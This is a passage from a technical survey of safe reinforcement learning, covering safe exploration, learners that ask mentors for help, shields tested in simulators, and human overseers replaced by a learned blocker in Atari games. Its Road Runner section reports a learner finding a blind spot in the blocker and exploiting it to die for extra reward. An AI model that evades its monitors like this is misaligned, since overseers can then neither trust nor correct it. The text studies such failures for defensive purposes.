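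The learner can avoid this risk by asking the expert whether a given door is safe. It needs at most nine questions to identify the fatal door, and 5.4 on average. If the expert opens a door instead of answering, the learner needs only one demonstration to survive, because it can use the same door forever. Finding the best door takes longer, since an expert who picks among the nine safe doors at random needs about 25 demonstrations on average to show them all.

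Now suppose the learner enters a new hall every day, with the fatal door in a new place. Earlier answers don't help, so it has to ask every day. If it guesses instead, with a 90% chance of surviving each day, its chance of surviving the next 20 days is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. But if the fatal door always has a cold handle, the learner may be able to stop asking after a few answers. Whether it can ever stop depends on how much it learns from one answer about the next situation.

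### Safety as the ability to return

A learner without an expert could try to take only steps that it can undo. Many exploration algorithms assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. A crashed helicopter cannot. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore make the ability to return part of the definition of safety. An exploration policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy π_r such that

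E[ Pr(the learner gets home from S_T by following π_r) ] ≥ δ

where S_T is the state in which someone recalls the learner. The expectation covers both the learner's route to S_T and its uncertainty about the transition probabilities.

Simpler definitions fail. A list of forbidden states is not enough, because the danger can depend on how often the learner visits a state. Requiring a way home in every world the learner considers possible is not enough either. If the way home is over a bridge in one world and through a tunnel in the other, and a wrong choice can't be undone, a learner that doesn't know which world it is in may choose wrong and never get back. Average probabilities can also mislead. Suppose a door behind the learner is either always locked or always unlocked, with equal probability. A model built on averages treats each try as an independent 50% chance, which gives a 99.9% chance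 of getting out within ten tries, when the true chance is 50%.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely. Their algorithm instead uses a lower bound on the probability of return. It computes this bound from the average transition probabilities, subtracting a penalty wherever the learner is uncertain. It first finds the best way to return from every state, then the best exploration that keeps the bound above δ, and repeats both calculations after every step. The resulting exploration is safe but may leave some states unvisited.

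This method still needs prior knowledge, because the probability of return is an average over beliefs the learner must hold before it starts. Those beliefs must also connect different states, so that the learner can find out about a state before entering it. In the hall of ten doors, the beliefs have no such connections. With δ = 0.95 the learner never opens a door, because it believes each gives only a 90% chance of return. With δ = 0.9 it may open one, but it then believes the next gives a chance of 8/9, so it stops. If the hall really has two fatal doors, the first door it opens is safe with probability 0.8, whatever the value of δ.

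A later algorithm, in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), gives similar guarantees that the agent can return, with less computation. It too needs a starting set of points the designer already knows to be safe, and it applies only where actions have predictable results.

### Delegating actions to an advisor

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) uses two small environments to show why a learner with no prior knowledge needs help. In the first, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. Such a state, from which the learner can never make up the loss, is called a trap. In the second environment, a and b are swapped. The learner cannot tell the environments apart until it has tried an action, so every algorithm fails in at least one of them.

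Theorists measure a learner's failures by regret, the difference between the expected total reward of the best policy and that of the learner. Many guarantees on regret assume that traps do not exist, or that someone resets the learner after each episode. Other guarantees compare the learner only with the best that is still possible from its current state. By that measure, a learner in a trap incurs no regret, because no action could do better there.

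Kosoy's learner can delegate any step to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. The advisor must be "sane", which means that it never enters a trap and that it takes the best action with probability greater than some ε, so an advisor whose actions are mostly mediocre can qualify. The learner starts with a list of N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour, and one of them must be true.

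At regular intervals, the learner samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would have some chance of taking the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the learner delegates to the advisor. The learner also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, so that unlikely hypotheses don't keep causing it to delegate. This creates a small risk of dropping the true hypothesis.

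The theorem bounds the regret, on a scale where 1 means losing all possible reward, by

C · [ N⁶ ln N (1/ε + |A|)(t + 1) ]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

where |A| is the number of actions, t measures the cost of recoverable mistakes, γ is the discount factor and C is a constant. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the learner plans. If it grows 10,000-fold, the bound on regret falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold. The rate of questions therefore falls towards zero.

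The learner delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so it is likely to learn something from each delegation. Kosoy shows that the expected information gain per delegation is at least of order ηε. The total expected gain cannot exceed the learner's initial uncertainty, ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N / (ηε).

The bound is very loose in practice. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and ε = 0.1, it drops below 1 only when the learner plans more than 46 million steps ahead, even if C is 1. The theorem also applies only when there are finitely many hypotheses and states.

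### Dangers that nobody has described

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) removes the restriction to finitely many states. Its learner can consider an infinite list of world-models, in which the next observation may depend on the entire past. The list must still include the true world.

At each step the learner ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. Such a learner avoids anything new, so it also has a mentor, an expert who acts on its behalf when asked. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers to the mentor if this estimate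 exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the learner does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it asks the mentor for help falls to zero. They also prove a safety theorem: with high probability, the learner will never cause an event that has not happened before, even one the designer never thought of.

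Let μ be the true world and E an event such as the drone flying into a power line. Let μ_E be a world identical to μ until E happens, after which every reward is zero. Until E happens, both worlds predict the same observations, so experience cannot make μ_E less probable relative to μ. If β is high enough, μ_E remains among the models the learner considers. Any policy about to cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the learner picks another policy or defers to the mentor.

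The probability that this protection ever fails is at most

(1 − β) / w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the probability that the learner gave to μ_E at the start. If that was 0.001, a failure probability of 1% requires β = 0.99999. But the designer cannot calculate w(μ_E) for a danger that nobody has thought of, and so cannot check whether a given β is high enough. The theorem also gives no protection against a repetition once the mentor has caused E. It requires a list of models rich enough to include μ_E, and in general no computer could carry out the calculations.

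A pessimistic learner can act differently from its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2. In the long run, the learner chooses heads more than half the time, however high β is. With high probability, it still avoids every action the mentor would never take, provided that a program with limited time and memory could recognise such actions.

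### When the questions cannot stop

In both of these results, the learner starts with a list that contains the truth. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the list with an assumption about similarity. If x and x′ are two situations, and the mentor would take action π(x′) in x′, then taking that action in x instead of the right one adds a risk of at most

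L · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations and L is a constant. They call this local generalization. The learner's aim is to avoid catastrophe over T steps nearly as well as the mentor. It never observes the risk of an action, because in reality one sees only whether an accident happened.

Similarity alone is too weak. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, then in the worst case the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows, even if its mentor never would cause one. The proof represents situations as numbers between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many small sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, independently of which is safe in the other sections. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and slightly risky in the middle.

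Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the learner makes a million decisions but asks only 1,000 questions. It asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, where it guesses wrong about half the time and so makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and the average is 1 in 40,000, but the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is only about 1 in 77,000.

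The mentor's behaviour in this example follows no pattern, so each answer helps only in its own section, much as in the hall whose fatal door moves every day. Plaut and colleagues prove that the rate of questions and the added risk of catastrophe can both fall to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible combination of answers. The class of rules "fly if the wind is below some limit, otherwise stay on the ground" has a VC dimension of 1. If the mentor flies at 8 metres per second, the agent can infer that the mentor would also fly at any lower speed.

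A finite VC dimension is enough if the environment draws situations from a distribution that is not too concentrated. If the environment can present any sequence of situations, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even the wind rule does not meet.

### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

The algorithm that achieves this mostly follows a standard method that gives each policy in the class a weight, and it updates the weights by occasionally asking the mentor questions at random times. Before taking an action, it also looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor, when asked, took that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks for help.

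The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the similarity check limits how much risk each mistake adds. The total added risk is at most about the number of mistakes times L times the largest distance the check allows. As T grows, the learner can reduce this distance faster than the mistakes accumulate, so the product goes to zero. The check doesn't make the learner ask too many questions, because a limited space can hold only so many situations that are far apart.

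*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. Regret here compares the learner's reward with that of a mentor who starts from the same state and then acts independently. It includes the reward lost by falling into a trap, even if the learner acts as well as possible afterwards. For example, if the mentor reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 forever while the learner falls into a trap at the first step, the regret is T − 1.

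Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than T. They split the regret into losses from worse actions and losses from being in worse states. The second kind is harder to control because the learner never sees the rewards or the risks. But since its behaviour does not depend on either, the earlier bound on added risk holds for every risk function that satisfies local generalization. By choosing risk functions that represent the probability of moving into particular states, they show that the learner's states stay close to the mentor's.

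Both bounds grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a state. Dividing by T gives a rough guide to the average regret and how often the agent asks for help. The table leaves out constants and smaller factors.

| Numbers describing a state | Rate after a million steps | Steps until the rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
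| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These are upper limits, and a learner may do much better in an easy environment. But a drone needs at least six numbers for its position and velocity alone. For such a system, the theorem shows that independence is possible in principle but doesn't guarantee it within a realistic time. The rates are poor because the learner has to ask questions across the whole space. Plaut and colleagues expect an initial set of recorded examples to help considerably.

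They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires heavy computation and exact distances between situations. Having those distances amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which does not exist. For example, a drone that mistakes a glass wall for open sky would not ask for help.

### What the mentor has to provide

The table sets out when the rate of questions can fall to zero.

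| Result | What the learner starts with | What the mentor must be like | Can the rate fall to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | A finite list of hypotheses, one of them true | Never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | Yes, and the learner becomes nearly optimal |
| Cohen and Hutter | Lists that contain the true world and the mentor's policy | No further condition | Yes, but with no limit on how long it takes |
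| Plaut and colleagues (2024), any mentor policy | Similarity between situations | A fixed policy | Not without near-certain catastrophe in the worst case |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | Similarity and a simple class of policies | A fixed policy from that class | Yes, and the learner approaches the mentor's level |

In all of these models, the mentor answers every question before the system acts. The theorems cover the number of questions but not the time the mentor spends waiting for them. Even if a learner asks only once in 10,000 steps, nobody knows in advance which step it will be, so someone has to remain on call. None of the models includes a mentor who is tired, distracted or slow.

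The mentor's safety also limits what the learner can achieve. Kosoy assumes the mentor is safe. Plaut and colleagues allow a poor mentor but measure the learner against that mentor, so if the mentor crashes on one flight in a hundred, a learner that crashes equally often has no regret. Cohen and Hutter's theorem rules out a first catastrophe only if the mentor would not cause one.

These models also assume that the mentor's choice depends only on information the learner has. A pilot who swerves to avoid a bird that the drone's camera cannot see breaks this assumption, and the learner may draw the wrong lesson from the swerve.

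The theorems assume a mentor who only has to act, whereas an overseer, as in the system Saunders and colleagues built, has to recognise that a proposed action is dangerous. Acting demands less of a person, because, as Cohen and Hutter point out, someone may fail to recognise a complicated route to disaster that they would never stumble into themselves. However, a learner with a mentor must know when to ask for help, while an overseer can step in even when the learner is confident and wrong.

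### What remains when the intervener leaves

In these theorems the learner can always ask again. Designers may instead want to train a learner under supervision and then remove the supervisor. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) analyses a way to do this. An advantage function measures how much better or worse an action is than following a reference policy. Here it measures how much risk a proposed action would add, and the intervener uses it to decide when to step in. The learner receives a penalty for each action that triggers an intervention, so designers can train it with ordinary algorithms that have no separate safety constraint.

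The analysis gives safety guarantees both during training and after the intervener is removed. A guarantee can survive the removal because, under the finished policy, the same episode with and without the intervener is identical until the first intervention. Removing the intervener can therefore change only the episodes in which it would have stepped in. If the supervised system crashes in 0.5% of episodes and the intervener steps in during 2%, the unsupervised system crashes in at most 2.5%.

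The protection therefore depends on whether the learner has stopped proposing the actions it was penalized for. In the Snake experiment of Könighofer and colleagues, the learner trained with a strict shield and penalties won 143 fewer of its 1,000 games without the shield than with it, so the shield must still have been correcting it in at least about one game in seven. Results were better in the 2021 experiments, where the supervised learner broke few if any constraints during training and the policy that remained afterwards reached a high return.

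How well the learner can perform depends on how often the intervener would have stopped the best policy. If an overcautious intervener in the hall of ten doors also blocks the door with the best reward, the penalties train the learner to avoid that door. The learner will probably keep avoiding it after the intervener leaves, because it has never seen what is behind the door.

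## Shielded learners tested in simulators

The safety proofs don't show how quickly a shielded learner will learn or how much reward it will give up. Researchers have measured both in simulators, where crashes do no damage and an unshielded learner can be run for comparison. The results mostly favour shields, but in most of these tests the shield's information about what was dangerous also came from the simulator.

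### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, a video game and the hot-water tank. In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall. A 9 × 9 grid also contained four bombs, and the robot could stay on a bomb for at most two steps in a row. A 15 × 9 grid contained an opponent that circled the centre. Computing the shield from an exact map took 2 seconds for the smaller grid and 0.6 seconds for the larger one.

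The robots used Q-learning, with a reward for each completed tour and a penalty for each broken rule. Only the unshielded robots had negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. On the smaller grid, one unshielded robot received especially large penalties for unsafe actions and never reached the score that the other robots did. On the larger grid, which had 135 cells, the only robot to find the best path had a shield, submitted a ranked list of three actions at each step and received no penalty for corrections. Shielded robots that proposed a single action, or that were penalized for corrections, settled on worse paths.

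The car had to drive clockwise around a block on a map of 480 × 480 pixels. It moved 3 pixels per step, could turn by at most 7.5 degrees per step, and used a deep Q-network, a form of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network. The shield took 2 seconds to compute, and its only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation. However, the shield had plenty of time to turn the car, since a car heading straight for a wall 60 pixels away has 20 steps before it hits and can turn parallel to the wall in 12.

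In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it could not surface if it had enough oxygen but had not yet picked up any divers. The shielded learner never broke either rule and performed the same as an unshielded one. The learner saw only the images on the screen, but the shield received the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers from the simulator's internal state, so it did not have to interpret the images.

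For the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues wrote a simulator in which energy use had several local minima, so a learner could easily settle on a mediocre water level. They tested Q-learning and SARSA, a related algorithm. Both found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

### Atari games with a short look-ahead

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) began by measuring how safe ordinary trained agents are. They wrote 43 safety properties for 30 or 31 Atari games (the paper gives both numbers). Some are easy to satisfy, such as not letting the gun overheat in Assault. Others require nearly perfect play, such as scoring a strike every time in Bowling. Giacobbe and Kroening acknowledge that the choice of properties is highly subjective.

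They tested seven sets of trained agents, which other researchers had built with five leading algorithms. Each agent played from 30 slightly different starting positions and passed only if it never broke the property being tested. Of the 301 combinations of agent and property, 72 (24%) passed. Every agent broke the same 24 of the 43 properties, and only 4 properties held for every agent. All the agents let the gun in Assault overheat, although a player can prevent this by not firing for a moment. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer (correlation 0.69), but a high score did not guarantee safety.

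The shield that Giacobbe and Kroening added needs no abstraction. Before each move, it uses the emulator, the program that imitates the old games console, to play out possible continuations a few steps ahead. It then picks the agent's highest-rated action that can begin a safe continuation. If no continuation is safe, it allows the agent's own choice. With a look-ahead of five steps and no further training, both agents they shielded satisfied all the properties that depend only on the last few moves.

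The shield did little for the other properties. One of the two agents still broke 26 of the 43 properties in every run, and the other broke 21. In Bowling, for example, the throw that misses all the pins happens hundreds of frames before the miss. A shield that computes the whole winning region would block the throw, but one that looks five steps ahead cannot. Looking much further ahead is impractical because the console's 18 possible actions allow up to 1.9 million continuations of five steps and 3.6 trillion of ten. The shield usually needs to check far fewer, because it tries the agent's own plan first and that plan is usually safe.

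This experiment shielded agents only after they had finished training. Nothing had stopped them from breaking the rules while they learned, so the experiment did not test safe exploration. The games were also deterministic once started, so the emulator could predict the future exactly. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) removes the need for an emulator by looking ahead in a model that the learner builds from experience, but the model's predictions are only approximate.

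### Drones in wind and robots beside lava

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates shields that were active from the start of training. A delivery drone had to reach its target without hitting buildings or a second drone. The shield assumed that the second drone was trying to cause a collision, so its safety guarantee held whatever that drone did. On average over five runs, the unshielded learner eventually earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but only after many collisions. The shielded learner had no collisions and needed a fraction of the training.

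A second demonstration replaced the other drone with wind, which had a 5% chance of displacing the delivery drone at each step. The shields blocked any action whose risk over the next 20 steps exceeded a threshold of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. The unshielded learner chose the shortest path, through a narrow gap close to the buildings. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, the learner still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls. With a threshold of 0, it flew around the buildings.

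As expected, lower thresholds led to fewer crashes, but the two shields that allowed some risk produced faster learning and higher rewards than either no shield or the strictest one. A threshold of 0.03 rules out any move that a single gust could turn into a crash, because that risk is at least 5%. It can still allow a move that would lead to a crash only after two gusts in a row, which have a probability of 0.25%. A threshold of 0 forbids both kinds of move and so closes the route between the buildings, which may explain why the strictest shield did worse.

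*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, published in June 2026, repeats this comparison in a set of grid worlds called MiniGridSafe. In one of them, a robot crosses slippery tiles beside lava and slips sideways with probability 0.1. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling in. The shields had thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the probabilities of two and three slips in a row, so they forced the robot to keep some distance from the lava. Over five runs, the robot earned high rewards early in training with either shield and fell in only a few times. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

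In another MiniGridSafe world, the robot had to avoid a patrolling adversary, and the shield had a threshold of 0. The shielded robot quickly learned to reach the goal without being caught. The unshielded robot never learned to avoid the adversary, and its reward stayed low. The shield handled the hardest part of the task both here and in the drone demonstration, but the unshielded drone learner eventually mastered that part by itself and caught up.

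### When the world changes after training

The learners in these grid worlds trained and worked in the same environment. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) changed the environment after training by adding obstacles that blocked the learner's usual path. The learner used Dyna-Q, which is Q-learning with extra practice in a model of the environment, and trained without a shield on grids of 6 × 6 or 7 × 7 cells.

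Without a shield, the learner followed its old path and hit an obstacle. A simple shield that replaced every unsafe move with "stop" prevented the collision, but the learner then stood in front of the obstacle forever because it kept proposing the same blocked move.

The predictive shield of Jin and colleagues intervenes earlier. It checks whether the learner's policy will remain safe for the next N steps. If not, it makes a temporary copy of the nearby Q-values and updates them in simulation, with the shield's corrections included. The learner then chooses its next move from the updated copy. With N = 0 the learner still got stuck in a loop, but with N = 1 it found a way round. Averaged over several starting positions, its paths were about 6% longer than the best possible.

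In another grid, a gate that had been open during training stayed closed until the third step. The table shows how much longer each learner's path was than the best one, with the average computing time per step in brackets.

| Method | Blocked path | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | Collides | Collides |
| No shield, retrained in the new grid | 0% (0.7 s) | 35% (0.7 s) |
| Shield that stops | Never arrives | 0% (0.7 s) |
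| Predictive shield, N = 0 | Never arrives | 7% (0.9 s) |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 6% (1.2 s) | 6% (0.9 s) |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 5% (1.8 s) | 5% (1.0 s) |

The shield that stops did best at the gate only because waiting happened to be the right decision. If the gate had stayed closed much longer, the learner would have lost time it could have spent walking round.

In all these tests, the shield had information about the new obstacles and the learner did not, so the results show how a learner can cope with a change that its shield already accounts for. Moving obstacles would be much harder. Jin and colleagues calculate that an obstacle moving one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either grid.

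### Masking, replacing and projecting

The stuck learner shows that the choice of a safe alternative affects performance. Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways of keeping a learner's actions safe. Masking lets the learner choose only among safe actions, projection changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, and replacement swaps it for another safe action, chosen at random in the main comparison. They tested the methods on balancing a pendulum upright and keeping a simulated quadrotor steady in a vertical plane despite disturbances. They ran five learning algorithms ten times each and used the same set of safe states for all three methods.

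No shielded learner broke the safety rules, but unshielded learners did, sometimes after they had stopped improving. On the quadrotor task, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection, probably because random replacements spread the learner's experience over all the safe actions, while projection concentrates it at the edge of the safe range.

Masking did worse than replacement, perhaps partly because of how Krasowski and colleagues applied it to continuous actions. They could not list every safe value, so they squeezed the full range of actions into the safe range:

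ã = (a − a_min)(s_max − s_min)/(a_max − a_min) + s_min

Here a is the learner's proposed action, ã is the action carried out, a_min and a_max are the ends of the full range, and s_min and s_max are the ends of the safe range. Suppose the full range is −30 to 30 and the safe range is −10 to 10. A proposal of 15 becomes 5, but a proposal of 6, which was already safe, becomes 2. The safe range must also have the same centre as the full range. If every action from −10 to 30 is safe, the method can still use only −10 to 10.

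With both replacement and projection, learners did best when penalized for each correction. These learners also needed the fewest corrections and earned more reward than the average unshielded learner. Updating on the action the shield carried out helped with projection but made replacement worse. These results are hard to reconcile with those from the larger grid world of 2017, where penalties kept the robot from finding the best path. They also conflict with the advice in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* to credit the reward to the shield's action. The best way to learn from corrections probably depends on the task and the algorithm.

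Evidence from other tasks is also mixed. Krasowski and colleagues cite two driving studies. In Brosowsky and colleagues (2021), the agent learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. In Wang (2022), the masked agent reached its goal less often than the agent with projection, though the masked agent had only three actions. In the energy systems studied by Ceusters and colleagues (2023), replacing unsafe actions with a fixed fail-safe action worked better than replacing them with random safe ones.

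Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to carry over to real systems because engineers often describe a complicated machine with a simple model plus a disturbance term. This argument is reasonable for the safety check but weaker for the ranking of the three methods, which depends on how learners explore and comes mainly from one task with six state variables.

### When shields speed learning up and when they slow it down

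Shields help most when rewards are rare and accidents end an attempt early. Suppose an untrained drone has a 5% chance of crashing at each step and needs 50 steps to reach its target. Only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its attempts last long enough to receive the reward. If a shield prevents the crashes, every attempt can last 50 steps, so the drone has many more chances to discover the target. The demonstrations with adversaries fit this pattern, since avoiding capture was the main difficulty.

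A shield makes little difference when its rules cover a small part of the task. In Seaquest, the shield controlled when the submarine had to surface or stay down, but the learner still had to find out how to dodge enemies and pick up divers.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also gives reasons a shield can slow learning. Visiting unsafe states can help a learner generalise, and a strict shield may block the best route, as the zero-risk shield did in the wind. A post-shield can slow exploration by overriding the learner's choices. Replacing an unsafe action with one similar to the learner's proposal, or with the next action on its list, reduces this problem. Overriding can also make it harder to learn which action produced which result.

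The comparisons also favour the shielded learner because its shield contains knowledge of the environment, while the unshielded learner usually starts with none. This knowledge can help even without blocking. In the experiments on partial observability, learners that received the shield's record of their possible positions often learned faster even though nothing blocked their actions. With the exact maps of the 2017 grid worlds, a planning program could have found safe paths without trial and error. A fairer test of blocking would give both learners the same information.

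### Where the shields got their knowledge

The table shows what the shields in several of these tests knew and how they came to know it.

| Test | What the shield knew | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grid worlds, 2017 | Walls, bombs and the opponent's possible moves | An exact model of the grid |
| Car, 2017 | Which sides were close to a wall | The car's exact position and heading |
| Seaquest, 2017 | Depth, oxygen and divers | The simulator's internal state |
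| Atari look-ahead | The results of the next five moves | The emulator itself |
| MiniGridSafe | Every transition and its probability | A model generated from the simulated world |
| Changed grids | The new obstacles | Given in advance |
| Pendulum and quadrotor | The physics and the largest disturbance | The equations that define the task |

When a zero-risk shield has this kind of knowledge, only an error in the proof or the software can cause a violation. A test without violations is therefore a useful check on both, but it gives almost no evidence about whether an engineer could build a correct model of a real street or factory. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes its environments and models as "aligned by construction". This makes the software easy to use, but it also rules out the kind of mismatch between model and environment that is most likely outside a simulator.

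The Atari experiments show that danger can be hard to identify even with full access to the simulated world. The console's memory holds only 128 bytes, but Giacobbe and Kroening found it difficult to work out what those bytes meant, so they labelled danger using the number of lives, the score and the colours of pixels on the screen. The pixel-based labels took the most work and were the most likely to contain mistakes.

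Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs an approximate model. They argue that some model is unavoidable when the set of safe actions depends on the state, and that their experiments show building one is worth the effort. That conclusion holds for a tank with known flow limits or a game with a readable oxygen supply, but the experiments did not include a task where a good model was difficult or impossible to obtain.

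Tests in small worlds also don't show how much computation a shield can need in larger ones. The software behind MiniGridSafe stores every state separately, which restricts it to small state spaces. Krasowski and colleagues found that one step in their safety check, converting the set of safe states into a list of inequalities, takes too much computation for systems with many variables.

Researchers can still use simulators to test whether a shield works with an imperfect model if they withhold information from the shield, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did with the transition probabilities.

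## Experiments in which a person blocks dangerous actions

The shields in the simulator tests used information from the simulator to identify danger. In the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, a person at first had to notice every danger, and a classifier then had to learn to recognize the same dangers.

### From the overseer to the blocker

At each step, the overseer sees the current state s and the learner's proposed action a. If the action is acceptable, the game executes it and the learner receives the ordinary reward. If it would be catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action a* to the game instead, and the learner receives a penalty r* in place of the reward. The overseer therefore acts as a post-shield that penalises the learner for each correction.

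The program records every pair (s, a) and whether the overseer blocked the action. The blocker, a neural network trained on these records, takes the screen image and the proposed action and outputs a danger score between 0 and 1. Once the blocker performs well on records kept out of its training, it permanently replaces the overseer.

The overseer watched for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down to give them time to react. The game then stopped while the blocker trained, and afterwards ran at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours with the blocker in place of the overseer. A drone in flight cannot be slowed down in this way, and Saunders and colleagues accept that the scheme does not suit inherently fast tasks.

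The blocker stops any action whose score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the learner proposes 1,000 actions, of which six are catastrophic. With a threshold of 0.5, the blocker might catch five of the six and wrongly stop four safe actions. With a threshold of 0.05, it might catch all six but wrongly stop 80 safe ones. A false alarm only blocks one safe action, while a miss is a catastrophe, so a lower threshold is better as long as the learner can still learn the game. Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the learner can learn.

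The blocker is trained only on situations that came up while the overseer was watching. As the learner improves, it reaches new parts of the game, where the blocker has to judge images unlike those in its training data. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the overseer back for further sessions when this happens, but their experiments used only one session.

### Dangers that a last-moment correction can avert

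Losing a life in an Atari game does no real harm, so Saunders and colleagues had to choose which outcomes to treat as catastrophic. They also simplified how replacement actions were chosen, though ideally the blocker would also learn this from the overseer.

| Game | Catastrophe | What happened to a blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone near the bottom of the screen | The paddle moved up instead |
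| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action went ahead without firing |
| Road Runner | Road Runner loses a life on Level 1 | The learner had to choose again |

All three catastrophes are "locally avoidable", meaning that the right action just before the catastrophe still prevents it. In Pong, a paddle at the edge of the forbidden zone can still move up, so the overseer only has to recognise that it is about to enter. But just before a player loses a point, it is often too late to reach the ball, because the decisive error came hundreds of frames earlier. An overseer who had to prevent lost points would need to play well and see far ahead.

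The overseer and the blocker did not have to work backwards from distant dangers, as a computed shield does, so these results apply only to dangers that can be seen and avoided at the last moment. For example, a driver can often avoid a parked car by braking late, but not if the road is icy.

### Zero catastrophes in two games out of three

Without oversight, learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the overseer and then the blocker in place, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. At that lower rate, 16 million frames would still include about 1,600 deaths.

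Saunders and colleagues then tested the Pong blocker on learners it had not been trained with, including several versions of A3C (the algorithm used in the original experiment) and one based on Double DQN, a form of deep Q-learning. One A3C learner had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every attempt to enter the zone, and all the learners still mastered the game. This is good evidence that a blocker can work with different learners when the danger is simple. In Pong, the danger depends on little more than the height of the paddle, which is always visible, and a very small network was enough to recognise it.

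### The blocker that missed a profitable way to die

An earlier blocker for Road Runner failed in a more informative way. In this game, a coyote chases the player, who earns points by eating birdseed. A learner can score more by dying at a precise moment, because it then repeats part of Level 1, where it earns more than it would on Level 2. The reward therefore encourages deaths that the blocker has to prevent.

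Deaths were rare early in training, apart from a few spikes. After 16 million frames, the learner learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The blocker did not stop it, presumably because this position looks different from the others, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

Saunders and colleagues compare the learner's exploration to a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The learner needs no information about the blocker. It tries many actions and learns to repeat any that the blocker misses and that earn a high reward. A blocker's error rate on recorded data can therefore greatly understate how often it will fail. For example, if the blocker misses only one kind of death in a thousand, the learner may come to die in that way every time.

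After this failure, Saunders and colleagues looked through the 20,000 frames in the blocker's training data and found mistakes in the labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

The overseers were two of the researchers, and they made these mistakes even though they knew exactly what to look for and were watching a slowed-down game. The researchers also cleaned the labels for Space Invaders before training the final blocker. Cleaning the labels can improve the blocker, but it cannot undo a catastrophe that the overseer failed to stop.

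### Why penalties did not replace blocking

Saunders and colleagues compared their scheme with one that used only penalties after an initial period. During that period, the overseer blocked catastrophic actions. Afterwards, the learner could carry them out but received a large penalty each time. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the learner could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe always left it worse off. In Space Invaders, the software reduced every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty could not be that large.

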